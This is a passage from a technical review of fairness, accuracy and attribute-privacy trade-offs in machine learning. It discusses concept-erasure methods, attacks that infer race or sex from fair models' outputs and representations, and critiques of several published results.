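The loss of accuracy from enforcing fairness varied greatly between tasks. One task was to predict high cheekbones in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, with groups defined by sex and age. Another was to predict employment from census records, with age as the protected attribute. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, the data-space curve was about 20 percentage points below the label-space curve where the fairness requirement was loose, and about 40 points below where it was strict. Since the label-space curve was almost flat at 100%, a nearly fair model was right only about 60% of the time. Equal opportunity can evidently reduce accuracy substantially on real data as well as in constructed examples.

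On FairFace, a set of face images from seven racial groups, the task was to predict sex, and there was no trade-off. The label-space estimate was 100% accurate, with a demographic parity gap of 3.1 points. A perfect predictor's parity gap equals the base-rate gap, so the base rates were nearly equal. The theorems predict little or no cost in that case.

Three existing methods for training fair representations did worse than the data-space estimate on FairFace. They reached 91.4% to 93.3% accuracy with parity gaps of about 6 points, compared with 94.4% and 3.1 points for U-FaTE. Part of the accuracy loss that experiments attribute to fairness may therefore come from the training method.

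Dehdashtian and colleagues also placed more than 1,000 pretrained image models on the same charts. Over 100 were CLIP models, which classify images by matching them to text descriptions, without being trained for the task. The other 900 or so were trained on labelled images, and a simple classifier made predictions from their representations. Most of the models were far from the estimated curves. The best of the 900 reached the data-space curve for CelebA, but only at its unfair end, with gaps above 11 points in equal opportunity and above 20 in demographic parity.

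On FairFace, more accurate CLIP models tended to be less fair, whereas among the 900 other models, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps in equal opportunity and equalised odds. We therefore can't tell from a correlation across existing models how much accuracy any one of them would lose if it were made fairer. A few models did better than the data-space curve, probably because they had trained on other large image collections. In practice, the region between the curves means that extra data can improve accuracy and fairness together.

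### Why linear erasure can fail

Many developers use representations from someone else's model, which they can't retrain. *Concept erasure* transforms such representations to remove one attribute while keeping as much else as possible. The earliest methods make the average representation the same for every group. This protects against linear attackers, who predict the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.

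An attacker can sometimes tell two groups apart perfectly even when their average representations are equal. Suppose each representation consists of two numbers. Half of group 0 has $(1,1)$ and half has $(-1,-1)$, while half of group 1 has $(1,-1)$ and half has $(-1,1)$. Both groups average $(0,0)$, and logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to either group. But an attacker who multiplies the two numbers gets $1$ for everyone in group 0 and $-1$ for everyone in group 1, so the attacker's advantage is 1.

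To rule out such attacks, an eraser must remove nonlinear dependence as well. One measure of it is the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the attribute:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,A)=\sum_{\alpha}\sum_{\beta}\mathrm{Cov}\big(\alpha(Z),\beta(A)\big)^2.$$

In the example, the product of the two numbers is a function $\alpha$ that covaries with the group. If the functions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a rich enough family, HSIC is zero only when $Z$ and $A$ are independent. Nobody has to list the functions. A *kernel*, a formula for how similar two points are, makes it possible to estimate the sum from $n$ people as

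$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ contain the similarities between every pair of representations and every pair of attributes, and $H$ subtracts averages. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, note that training an encoder to defeat a classifier has no such guarantee: with common loss functions, the classifier can fail although some dependence remains.

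### Obliviator

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use HSIC to remove an attribute gradually, so they can measure the loss of accuracy along the way. $Z_0$ is the original representation, and $Z_i$ is the version at the start of round $i$. Each round has two steps.

*Step 1.* A small network turns $Z_i$ into a new representation $W$. Its training minimizes

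$$\mathrm{HSIC}(W,A)-\tau_Y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(W,Y)-\tau_0\,\mathrm{HSIC}(W,Z_0)-\tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(W,Z_i),$$

where the $\tau$s are chosen weights. The first term removes the attribute and the others preserve useful information. If no target labels are available, the $Y$ term drops out.

In step 2, Obliviator searches for functions of $W$ that covary strongly with $Y$, $Z_0$ and $Z_i$ but not with the attribute, and uses their values as $Z_{i+1}$. This makes useful information more accessible before the next round of removal.

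After each round, Akbari and colleagues trained ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines, a different kind of nonlinear classifier) and recorded the highest accuracy. Neural attackers alone can miss information that is still in the representation. When the researchers tried to erase gender with a single four-layer network instead of repeated rounds, the neural attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine still recovered gender about 80% of the time. After they compressed the representation as in step 2, the neural attackers also reached about 80%.

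The Obliviator paper tests its method on online biographies, where the task is to predict one of 28 professions and the attribute is gender, and on tweets, where the attribute is race. The race labels record whether a tweet uses African-American or Standard American English. With representations from BERT, an early language model, that had been fine-tuned for each task, the best older method left attackers' accuracy at recovering the attribute 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator reduced it to chance on every dataset. Partway along the curve for biographies, attackers recovered gender about 60% of the time and a classifier still predicted the profession about 85% of the time. When the erasure also used the profession labels, reducing gender accuracy from 63% to chance took about 95% of the running time.

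The cost was much larger when race and sentiment were linked in the data. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues changed the mix of dialects among happy and sad tweets. In the 80/20 version, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African-American English. The erasure did not use the sentiment labels.

| Mix of dialects | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy once attackers recover race only 55% of the time |
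|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60/40 | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70/30 | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80/20 | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The drop in accuracy is in the direction the theorems imply, but the labels alone don't force it down to 57.8%. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the 80/20 version has a base-rate gap of 0.6. A race accuracy of 55% corresponds to an advantage of about 0.1, so the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.5, which still permits 75% accuracy overall. The original classifier's accuracy was already below that. If the test tweets had a more even mix, the bound permits even higher accuracy.

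Akbari and colleagues blame the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of how race and the representation are related. A developer who erases an attribute using unrepresentative data may lose accuracy because of a correlation that hardly exists among the people the model will be used on.

### Do better models make erasure cheaper?

Akbari and colleagues also used the biographies to compare language models. They erased gender from the representations of BERT, GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, without fine-tuning any of them. GPT-2's curve was close to BERT's, while Llama lost less accuracy at each level of erasure. DeepSeek did best. When the erasure used the profession labels, accuracy in predicting gender from its representations fell to chance, with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting professions.

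Their explanation is that more capable models keep gender and profession more separate, so an eraser can remove one without damaging the other. If so, much of the measured cost comes from the model's representation and not from how gender and profession are related in the world. That is plausible, but four models are a small sample, and they differ in more than capability. The Llama and DeepSeek representations have 2,048 and 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for the other two, and the larger size might by itself leave more room to separate attributes. All four models are also far behind current ones, so it would be easy to test whether the trend continues in newer models.

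### Density matching

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) proposes a simpler method, LEOPARD. It discards some directions in the representation space, chosen so that the groups' distributions match as closely as possible, and leaves the rest unchanged. It measures the mismatch with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, another kernel-based quantity, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. The version below first applies a linear eraser. FaRM and KRaM are older methods that erase with neural networks.

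| Text and method | Attribute recovered | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Biographies, FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Biographies, KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Biographies, LEOPARD keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Biographies, LEOPARD keeping 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Tweets, no erasure | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| Tweets, FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Tweets, KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
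| Tweets, LEOPARD keeping 15 of 300 dimensions | 57.2% | 70.2% |

On biographies, LEOPARD hid gender about as well as KRaM and kept 14 points more accuracy. On tweets, both older methods hid race better and lost less accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's linear projection, which has to discard many dimensions to remove race if the representation encodes it nonlinearly. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both the erasure method and the data, and the loss measured with one method is only an upper estimate of the loss that erasure requires.

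The biographies also show that an audit can easily miss a leak. With 50 dimensions left, attackers recovered gender 54.1% of the time, barely above the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. But the classifier still assigned women and men to the 28 occupations at different rates, and the absolute differences added up to 0.29. An attacker who sees only the predicted occupation can guess whichever gender receives that prediction at a higher rate. This gives an advantage of half the sum, 0.145, or a balanced accuracy of 57%. Since the occupation is predicted from the full representation, the representation must leak at least as much.

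### How much information can survive perfect erasure?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a ceiling that applies to every method. It measures usefulness by the mutual information $I(Z;Z_0)$, the number of bits that the erased representation reveals about the original. If $Z$ reveals nothing about the attribute, then

$$I(Z;Z_0)\le H(Z_0\mid A).$$

The paper assumes that each original representation occurs in only one group, so $Z_0$ determines $A$ and the ceiling equals $H(Z_0)-H(A)$. With two equally large groups, $H(A)$ is one bit, so perfect erasure could in principle preserve all but one bit of the information in the original representation.

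The paper's method reaches this ceiling when the groups have the same distribution up to relabelling. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of male nurses, male surgeons, female nurses and female surgeons, with one original representation for each kind of person. An eraser can give all nurses one new representation and all surgeons another, which removes gender and keeps one of the original two bits of information.

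However, the eraser could instead pair male nurses with female surgeons, and male surgeons with female nurses. This also hides gender perfectly and keeps one bit, but nobody can tell from the result who is a nurse. The ceiling limits only the number of bits kept, so a representation can reach it and still be useless for a particular task.

In tests on artificial data, linear methods kept most of the information but leaked the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute but lost much of the information. The new method reached the upper limit on retained information when the groups' distributions matched. When they don't match, it can still erase the attribute perfectly by adding randomness, but it loses more information. On real text embeddings, the method has to estimate the distributions from samples, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

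### An experiment that varied the correlation

The most direct test would vary only the correlation between the target and the private attribute. Alsulaimawi and Liu (2026) report such an experiment on synthetic data in *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release*. They trained an encoder to preserve the target while preventing a classifier from predicting the private attribute, and varied the correlation between 0 and 1. They scored predictions of both attributes by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

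| Correlation | Useful attribute, unprotected | Useful attribute, protected | Private attribute, unprotected | Private attribute, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.943 | 0.531 |
| 0.4 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.547 |
| 0.8 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.568 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.867 | 0.981 | 0.592 |

As expected, protection reduces accuracy more as the correlation rises. But the last row can't be right if "correlation" has its usual meaning. A correlation of 1 makes each attribute an exact linear function of the other, so an attacker could reuse the classifier for the useful attribute and score 0.867, not the reported 0.592. Either the attributes were not perfectly correlated or the audit missed most of the leak. A missed leak is more likely because the audit's attacker had the same architecture as the attacker the encoder had learned to defeat.

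The first row is also puzzling because its four numbers are identical to those that Alsulaimawi and Liu report for a different test, in which the useful attribute is the sum of two handwritten digits and the private one is whether the sum is odd. Odd and even sums both average 9, so the correlation is indeed zero, but the sum determines the private attribute. An encoder could hide it by revealing only that the sum is, say, "8 or 9". A classifier could then identify the exact sum only about half the time, yet its AUC, averaged over the 19 possible sums, would be about 0.97, so a high AUC does not rule out a large loss of accuracy.

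Alsulaimawi and Liu acknowledge that they describe the synthetic data too briefly for others to replicate the experiment. The experiment's figures shouldn't count as an estimate of the cost until someone repeats it with a full description and stronger attackers.

### Negligible costs in public policy

Some real systems can seemingly be made fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied models that help governments and other organizations decide who should receive limited resources. They found negligible trade-offs in several policy areas, even when they varied the amount of resources, the time period and the relative sizes of the protected groups.

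This doesn't contradict the theorems. As the Adult census data showed, the bounds set a minimum for total errors, not for the errors that fairness adds, and a model that predicts human behaviour usually makes many errors even without a fairness constraint. The bounds also concern demographic parity and hidden group membership, and set no minimum for criteria that a perfect predictor satisfies.

Small adjustments for fairness also lose little accuracy when a programme allocates a scarce resource. Suppose the programme can help 100 people, and the last ten it selects from one group each have a 62% chance of needing help. If the next ten candidates in another group each have a 60% chance, giving them the places instead loses only 0.2 correct selections on average. The loss grows if fairness requires many such changes, or if the groups' chances differ more near the cut-off.

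Rodolfa and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by making decisions fairer, whereas the erasure experiments measured how much is lost by making an attribute impossible to recover. A programme can change who receives help by using different cut-offs for different groups, without altering the representation. This can make decisions fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, but someone who obtains the representation can infer the attribute as easily as before.

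## Does a fair model also hide the protected attribute?

Many outsiders see only a model's decisions, not its representation, and fairness may hide the protected attribute from them. An attacker can use a decision to infer someone's group only if approval rates differ between groups, and demographic parity makes those rates equal. Aalmoes and colleagues therefore argue that group fairness and attribute privacy are aligned, because fairness training also protects the attribute without reducing accuracy any further than fairness already does.

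As before, the private attribute is also the protected one ($P=A$). The argument that a fair model also hides the protected attribute is right for demographic parity when applied to decisions. It fails for equalised odds and for representations, and it can fail even for decisions if the attacker has other information.

### The best attack on a yes/no decision

An attacker who sees only a yes/no decision has just four rules to choose from. Two of them ignore the decision and always guess the same group, so their advantage is zero. The other two guess one group after a "yes" and the other group after a "no". Their advantage is the difference between the groups' approval rates, which is the demographic parity gap. Converting this advantage into balanced accuracy gives

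$$\text{best balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\Delta_{\mathrm{parity}}\right).$$

Choosing between the rules at random doesn't help the attacker, because it only averages their results. Aalmoes and colleagues proved this formula without assumptions about the model or the data. If the parity gap is zero, the attacker can do no better than guess at random.

The formula doesn't cover scores, because two groups can have equal approval rates but very different scores. Suppose half of group 0 scores 0.6 and half scores 0.4, while half of group 1 scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group, but anyone who sees an applicant's score knows their group. Aalmoes and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition for scores. They prove that the best attack is no better than guessing exactly when the whole distribution of scores is the same in both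 groups.

### Tests on four datasets

To test the argument, Aalmoes and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on four datasets without race or sex as an input, and measured how well an attacker could recover these attributes from the networks' outputs.

| Data | Target label | Attack on decisions (race / sex) | Attack on scores (race / sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | income above $50,000 | 56% / 58% | 61% / 68% |
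| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | reoffending | 62% / 57% | 62% / 57% |
| MEPS (patients) | heavy use of medical services | 53% / 55% | 60% / 62% |
| LFW (faces) | age over 35 | 61% / 78% | 61% / 79% |

They then trained fair models with two standard methods. *Exponentiated gradient descent* trains several classifiers under a demographic parity constraint and picks one at random for each decision. *Adversarial debiasing* trains the model against a second network, which is trained to predict the group from the model's scores. On all four datasets, attack success fell to about 50%, both on decisions from the first method and on scores from the second. For decisions, the measured success matched the formula except when it was so close to 50% that the attacker's chosen rule did slightly worse than guessing on new people.

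In one test, the researchers trained models on census records from Alabama and gave the attacker labelled records from other states. Both fairness methods still reduced the attack's success.

The fair models were less accurate at their main task. Exponentiated gradient descent lowered accuracy by 15% on the census data and by 5% on MEPS. The census loss is suspiciously large. An ordinary model from the same team was 83% accurate on these records, so the fair model was about 70% accurate at best. A model that predicts "no" for everyone satisfies demographic parity and would be right about 75% of the time on the Adult version of the census data. Parity therefore doesn't require a loss this large, and most of it probably comes from the training method.

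The same researchers were less optimistic in an earlier paper, *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022). They audited these two fairness methods on five datasets and found that the leak varied greatly with the proportions of the groups in the data. They called the effect of fairness training on attribute privacy unpredictable. The formula for decisions suggests one reason. The leak depends on the finished model's parity gap on new people, so a fairness method that fails to close the gap also fails to hide the attribute. A developer therefore has to measure that gap rather than assume that a fairness method protects the attribute.

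### Why equalised odds reveals the group

A model that satisfies equalised odds generally doesn't satisfy demographic parity. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that, under equalised odds, an attacker who sees the model's decisions can do better than guessing the protected attribute at random unless base rates are equal across groups or the predictions are unrelated to the true labels. A short calculation shows why, and how large the leak is.

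Let $t$ be the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, which equalised odds makes the same in both groups. If $b_a$ is the base rate in group $a$, the share of that group predicted positive is

$$r_a=t\,b_a+f\,(1-b_a)=f+(t-f)\,b_a.$$

Subtracting one group's share from the other's removes the first $f$, so

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{parity}}=|t-f|\;\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}.$$

Suppose the lender approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group. It then approves $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=58\%$ of group 0 and $0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6=42\%$ of group 1. The parity gap is 0.16, which is 0.8 times the base-rate gap, and the attacker's balanced accuracy is 58%.

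The factor $|t-f|$ measures how informative the predictions are. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that treats repayers and defaulters alike. A model that satisfies equalised odds exactly can therefore reduce the attacker's advantage to zero only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are uninformative.

This rules out only the combination of all three. The lender can have any two of them:

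| Policy | True positive rate (group 0 / group 1) | False positive rate | Approval rate | Attacker's balanced accuracy | Errors among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict perfectly | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Approve 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 58% / 42% | 58% | 100 |
| Approve all repayers and 100 defaulters from group 1 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 33% | 60% / 60% | 50% | 100 |
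| Approve half of all applicants by lottery | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% | 500 |

Two of these policies make 100 errors each, but the errors fall on different people. One approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but its decisions reveal something about each applicant's group. The other approves every repayer and 100 defaulters from group 1. Its decisions hide the group, but a defaulter has a one-in-three chance of a loan in group 1 and no chance in group 0. It still satisfies equal opportunity, which only requires that repayers in both groups be approved at the same rate. So the conflict with perfect privacy arises from requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates.

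The conflict also limits the accuracy of models that leak a little. If the lender satisfies equalised odds and keeps the attacker's advantage to 0.05, $t-f$ can be at most 0.25. It could approve 60% of repayers and 35% of defaulters, for example, which is a poor way to choose borrowers.

The leak remains when equalised odds holds only approximately. If neither rate differs between the groups by more than $\delta$, the parity gap is at least $|t-f|\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}-\delta$, with $t$ and $f$ taken from either group. With rates near 90% and 10% and a $\delta$ of 0.03, the lender's gap is at least about 0.13.

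How much this matters depends on the data. Aalmoes and colleagues report base-rate gaps from 0.05 to 0.27 for the census, COMPAS and MEPS data. A model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would let an attacker reach 52% with the smallest gap and 61% with the largest.

Aalmoes and colleagues conclude that equalised odds reduces the risk of attribute inference without removing it. That is often true, but enforcing equalised odds can also increase the risk. The lopsided lender approves half of each group, so its decisions give an attacker no information about group membership. If it instead approved 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups, it would be more accurate and satisfy equalised odds, but the attacker's balanced accuracy would rise from 50% to 58%.

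### Why a fair decision doesn't make the representation private

Any yes/no rule that an attacker applies to $Z$ could also serve as a prediction. The attacker's advantage is therefore the largest demographic parity gap of any yes/no prediction that someone could make from the representation:

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\max_{h}\;\Delta_{\mathrm{parity}}(h(Z)).$$

If the advantage is zero, every prediction made from the representation satisfies demographic parity. If it is 0.05, no prediction can have a parity gap above 0.05. This is useful to a hospital that shares representations with other organizations, because the guarantee covers tasks that the hospital never thought of and classifiers that it will never see. (A classifier that also uses other data about the patients can still have a larger gap.)

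A perfectly private representation gives every prediction made from it a parity gap of zero. When base rates differ between groups, no informative prediction from it can therefore satisfy equalised odds.

Demographic parity doesn't guarantee that a representation hides the protected attribute, because parity in one prediction limits only one of the rules an attacker might use to infer it. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for each applicant: the decision of a policy that approves 60% of each group, and the applicant's group. The classifier uses only the first number, so its decisions satisfy demographic parity exactly. But an attacker who obtains the representation can read the group from the second number and has an advantage of 1.

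That encoder is contrived, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. A training method that compares only the model's decisions or scores across groups doesn't penalize group information in earlier layers, as long as the final layer doesn't use it.

Explanations of a model's decisions can also reveal the protected attribute. *Attribution* methods, for example, list how much each input contributed to a decision. The survey *SoK* describes experiments on four datasets and four types of model in which explanations alone revealed race or sex better than predictions did. Giving the attacker both didn't consistently improve the results. A lender that approves both groups at the same rate could therefore still reveal an applicant's group by explaining its decisions.

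### Fairness training and attacks on face classifiers

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, measured how much fairness training protects outputs and representations. They trained more than 400 models, covering three face-image datasets and five kinds of fairness training. In the main experiments, 90% of the training images came from one group, which made the original models unfair, while the test images were balanced. The table below gives the attackers' accuracy when they had access to the original model, its fairer replacement, or both.

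| Data and target | Attribute inferred | Scores: original | Scores: fair | Scores: both | Representation: original | Representation: fair | Representation: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | gender | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| UTKFace, race | gender | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| FairFace, race | gender | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |
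| UTKFace, gender | race | 56.9% | 52.0% | 64.3% | 70.4% | 69.4% | 73.8% |
| FairFace, gender | race | 61.0% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 77.4% |

Fairness training made the scores much less revealing of the protected attribute but left the representations almost as revealing as before, as we would expect from the example of the two-number encoder. On CelebA, the equalised-odds gap between the groups fell from 21.7 percentage points to 5.6, but the accuracy of inferring gender from the representation fell by only half a point.

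The scores are also a little less protected than they appear, because an attacker who is right 47.5% of the time can reverse every guess and be right 52.5% of the time, provided the pattern is stable enough to notice. The balanced test images also favour equalised odds. If smiling is equally common among the men and women in the test set, equalised odds implies demographic parity, which prevents the decisions from revealing sex. The same fair model could reveal more in a population where men and women smile at different rates.

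Fairness training did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. On CelebA, accuracy at recognizing smiles rose from 87.6% to 90.5%. The original model had been trained mostly on one gender and then tested on a balanced set, so fairness training corrected an error that had been hurting both accuracy and fairness.

In every case, an attacker with access to both the original model and the fair one did better than an attacker with access to only one of them. Fairness training shifts scores differently for different groups, so the change in a person's score is a clue to their group. Suppose the lender first predicts repayment perfectly and then switches to approving all repayers and 100 defaulters from group 1. The new decisions alone reveal nothing about the group. But someone who compares them with the old decisions for the same applicants will find 100 people whose answer changed from "no"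 to "yes", all in group 1.

Comparing the two models revealed more as the fairness gap between them grew, and Tian and colleagues found the same pattern with the other fairness methods they tried. So a correction that greatly improves fairness can carry the most risk if the old model's outputs are still available. Someone may have saved them before an update, and companies often keep old versions of a model for audits.

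A company can reduce this risk by restricting access to the old model, rounding its scores or releasing only yes/no decisions. Tian and colleagues also tried differentially private training. On CelebA, it reduced the success rate of the attack that uses both models from 75.2% to 57.3% for scores and from 87.6% to 67.1% for representations, but it also made the models less accurate at their main task. The defence is partial, because an attacker who is right two-thirds of the time still learns a good deal.

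### What the attacker already knows

Under demographic parity, a decision alone reveals nothing about an applicant's group, but a little extra information can reveal it. At the lopsided lender, all borrowers in group 0 repay, while 150 of the 250 borrowers in group 1 default. A debt collector who learns that a borrower has defaulted therefore knows that the borrower belongs to group 1, even though the lender approves both groups at the same rate.

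By contrast, if the collector already knows whether someone repaid, a decision that satisfies equalised odds adds no information about that person's group. Among repayers, both groups have the same approval rate, and the same is true among defaulters. Which fairness criterion best protects an attribute therefore depends on what the attacker already knows.

Knowing that a model is fair can help an attacker infer the protected attribute. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, studied an attacker who wants to recover this attribute for everyone in a model's training data. The attacker knows the model's predictions for these people and starts with a guess for each person based on other available information. For example, if the guesses imply approval rates of 55% and 45% for two groups, but the company has announced that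 the rates are equal, some of the guesses must be wrong. The attacker then makes the smallest set of changes that fits the announcement, starting with the least certain guesses.

Ferry and colleagues tested this correction on three datasets, with two fair training methods and four fairness definitions, and found that it made the guesses more accurate. The attacker needs only the model's predictions and the fairness information, plus the original labels for definitions that refer to them, such as equalised odds. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works.

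Aalmoes and colleagues object that companies are unlikely to reveal such details about their training. But the fairness information may already be public. For example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule" compares the rates at which employers select different groups, so an attacker can guess that a company has tried to comply. Ferry and colleagues found that the correction still worked well when the attacker had to estimate how fair the model was.

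This is consistent with the theorem about decisions, which limits what a single decision reveals to someone with no other information. Ferry and colleagues' attacker combines many decisions with prior guesses and a fact about the whole group. A company could reasonably publish its fairness results despite this risk, since outsiders need them to check for discrimination, but it should assume an attacker knows them too.

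### Inferring the makeup of the training data

An attacker may care more about the population a model was trained on than about individuals. For example, a competitor might want to know whether a shop's customers are mostly young. Inferring such properties from a model is called *distribution inference*. Naidu (2026) argues in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* that fairness training protects against it.

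In Naidu's experiments, a model first learns from one group only, such as men. The developer then trains it further on the other group, with a penalty for violating equalised odds, and usually mixes in some of the original data so that the model doesn't forget what it learned first. The attacker compares the model's accuracy on the two groups and infers that it was trained on the group where it does better.

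| Data and attribute | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after |
|---|---|---|
| US census survey, sex | 14.3 points | 2.5 points |
| US census survey, race | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| German credit records, sex | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| UTKFace, race | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Online biographies, sex | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The gap shrank in all but one of these tests. In a further test on law students, the gap for race roughly halved, from 49.8 to 25.2 points, which still leaves an obvious clue. Naidu attributes the partial failure to the small size of the second group and the large difference in base rates.

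The fairness penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. When Naidu repeated the census test for sex without the penalty, the gap still fell from about 14 points to 4.2, compared with 2.5 with it. Most of the improvement evidently came from showing the model data from both groups. A very strong penalty worked less well, leaving a gap of 10.8 points.

Naidu also offers a proof that the attacker's advantage is at most the violation of equalised odds (the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate), multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the two possible training populations differ. The proof uses the same share of positive labels for both populations, so it assumes equal base rates. The lender that approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups satisfies equalised odds exactly, so the bound implies that it reveals nothing,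 yet its approval rates differ by 16 points between the groups. The bound omits the term $|t-f|\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}$.

The experiments don't expose this problem because they measure differences in accuracy, while the proof concerns differences in the share of positive predictions. The two can diverge completely. The same lender is 90% accurate in each group, so the attacker in Naidu's experiments would see no gap. An attacker who compared approval rates would see one immediately. Naidu does derive the accuracy gap that remains under equalised odds when base rates differ:

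$$|t+f-1|\,\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}.$$

This is zero for the lender because $0.9+0.1=1$. The condition $t+f=1$ means only that the model is equally accurate on positive and negative cases. Naidu describes such a model as no better than random, but a random model has $t=f$.

Fairness training can help hide which population a model learned from, but equalised odds guarantees this only when base rates are equal, which is also the condition under which it hides a person's group.

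### When privacy means something else

Researchers who report a conflict between fairness and privacy often mean differential privacy, which protects individual records. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) proved that differential privacy can make it impossible to equalise false positive and false negative rates exactly, even for a developer who knows the true distribution of the data.

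If a training method satisfies the strict form of differential privacy and guarantees exact fairness on every dataset, in practice it can output only classifiers that give everyone the same answer. Under strict differential privacy, changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Any dataset can be turned into any other of the same size by changing one record at a time, so a classifier that the method might output for one dataset must have some chance of being output for all of them. To guarantee exact fairness, the method can therefore output only classifiers that would be fair on every dataset of that size.

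This is a much narrower obstacle than the conflict between equalised odds and attribute privacy. Cummings and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that is differentially private, useful and approximately fair with high probability. *How unfair is private learning? (2022)* points out that the impossibility result applies only to the strict form of differential privacy, which developers rarely use.

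The result also depends on the kind of decision. Khalili, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems*, considered an employer who can hire only a fixed number of applicants. The employer selects people at random but gives those with higher scores a better chance, which makes the selection differentially private. Under certain conditions, this procedure also satisfies equal opportunity exactly and chooses qualified people more often than a plain lottery would. The procedure is less accurate than choosing the applicants with the highest scores.

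None of these results shows whether a model hides a person's sex or race. A differentially private model can still reveal either. If it also satisfies equalised odds, the formula for how much its decisions reveal about a person's group is the same as for any other model.

For language models, "privacy" can mean something different again. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) define *privacy awareness* as the share of privacy-related questions that a model handles properly, for example by refusing to disclose someone's personal information. *Fairness awareness* is the same measure for questions that invite biased answers. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters, using four methods on each, and found that teaching privacy awareness reduced fairness awareness.

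In Qwen2, full fine-tuning raised privacy awareness from 74% to 79% and lowered fairness awareness from 67% to 54%. Fairness awareness fell in all 16 combinations of model and method. But privacy awareness also fell in six of them, including all four for Llama 2, and a trade-off between fairness and privacy doesn't easily explain those cases. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may have damaged the models' earlier safety training.

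Qian and colleagues suggest that fairness and privacy depend partly on the same neurons, so training for one disturbs the other. They set to zero the weights that were important for both kinds of question, except those that the models needed for general tasks. Both scores then rose in all four models, to 75% for fairness and 84% for privacy in Qwen2. The conflict in these models therefore seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning, whereas a difference in base rates forces a conflict between equalised odds and attribute privacy however the developer trains the model.

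## How are the three goals trained together?

Fair decisions don't hide the group in the representation, so a developer who wants both has to train the encoder for both. Most methods add up one loss for each goal:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{fair}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}+\lambda_{\text{priv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}}.$$

The first loss measures errors in predicting the target label. The second measures a difference between groups, such as the gap between their average scores. Both are easy to compute. The third should measure what the best possible attacker could learn, but nobody can compute that during training. Methods differ mainly in their substitute for it. Some train an attacker alongside the encoder, and others use bounds from information theory.

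As before, the private attribute is also the protected one ($P=A$), except in two experiments that hide a person's identity or an image's exact class.

### Training against an adversary

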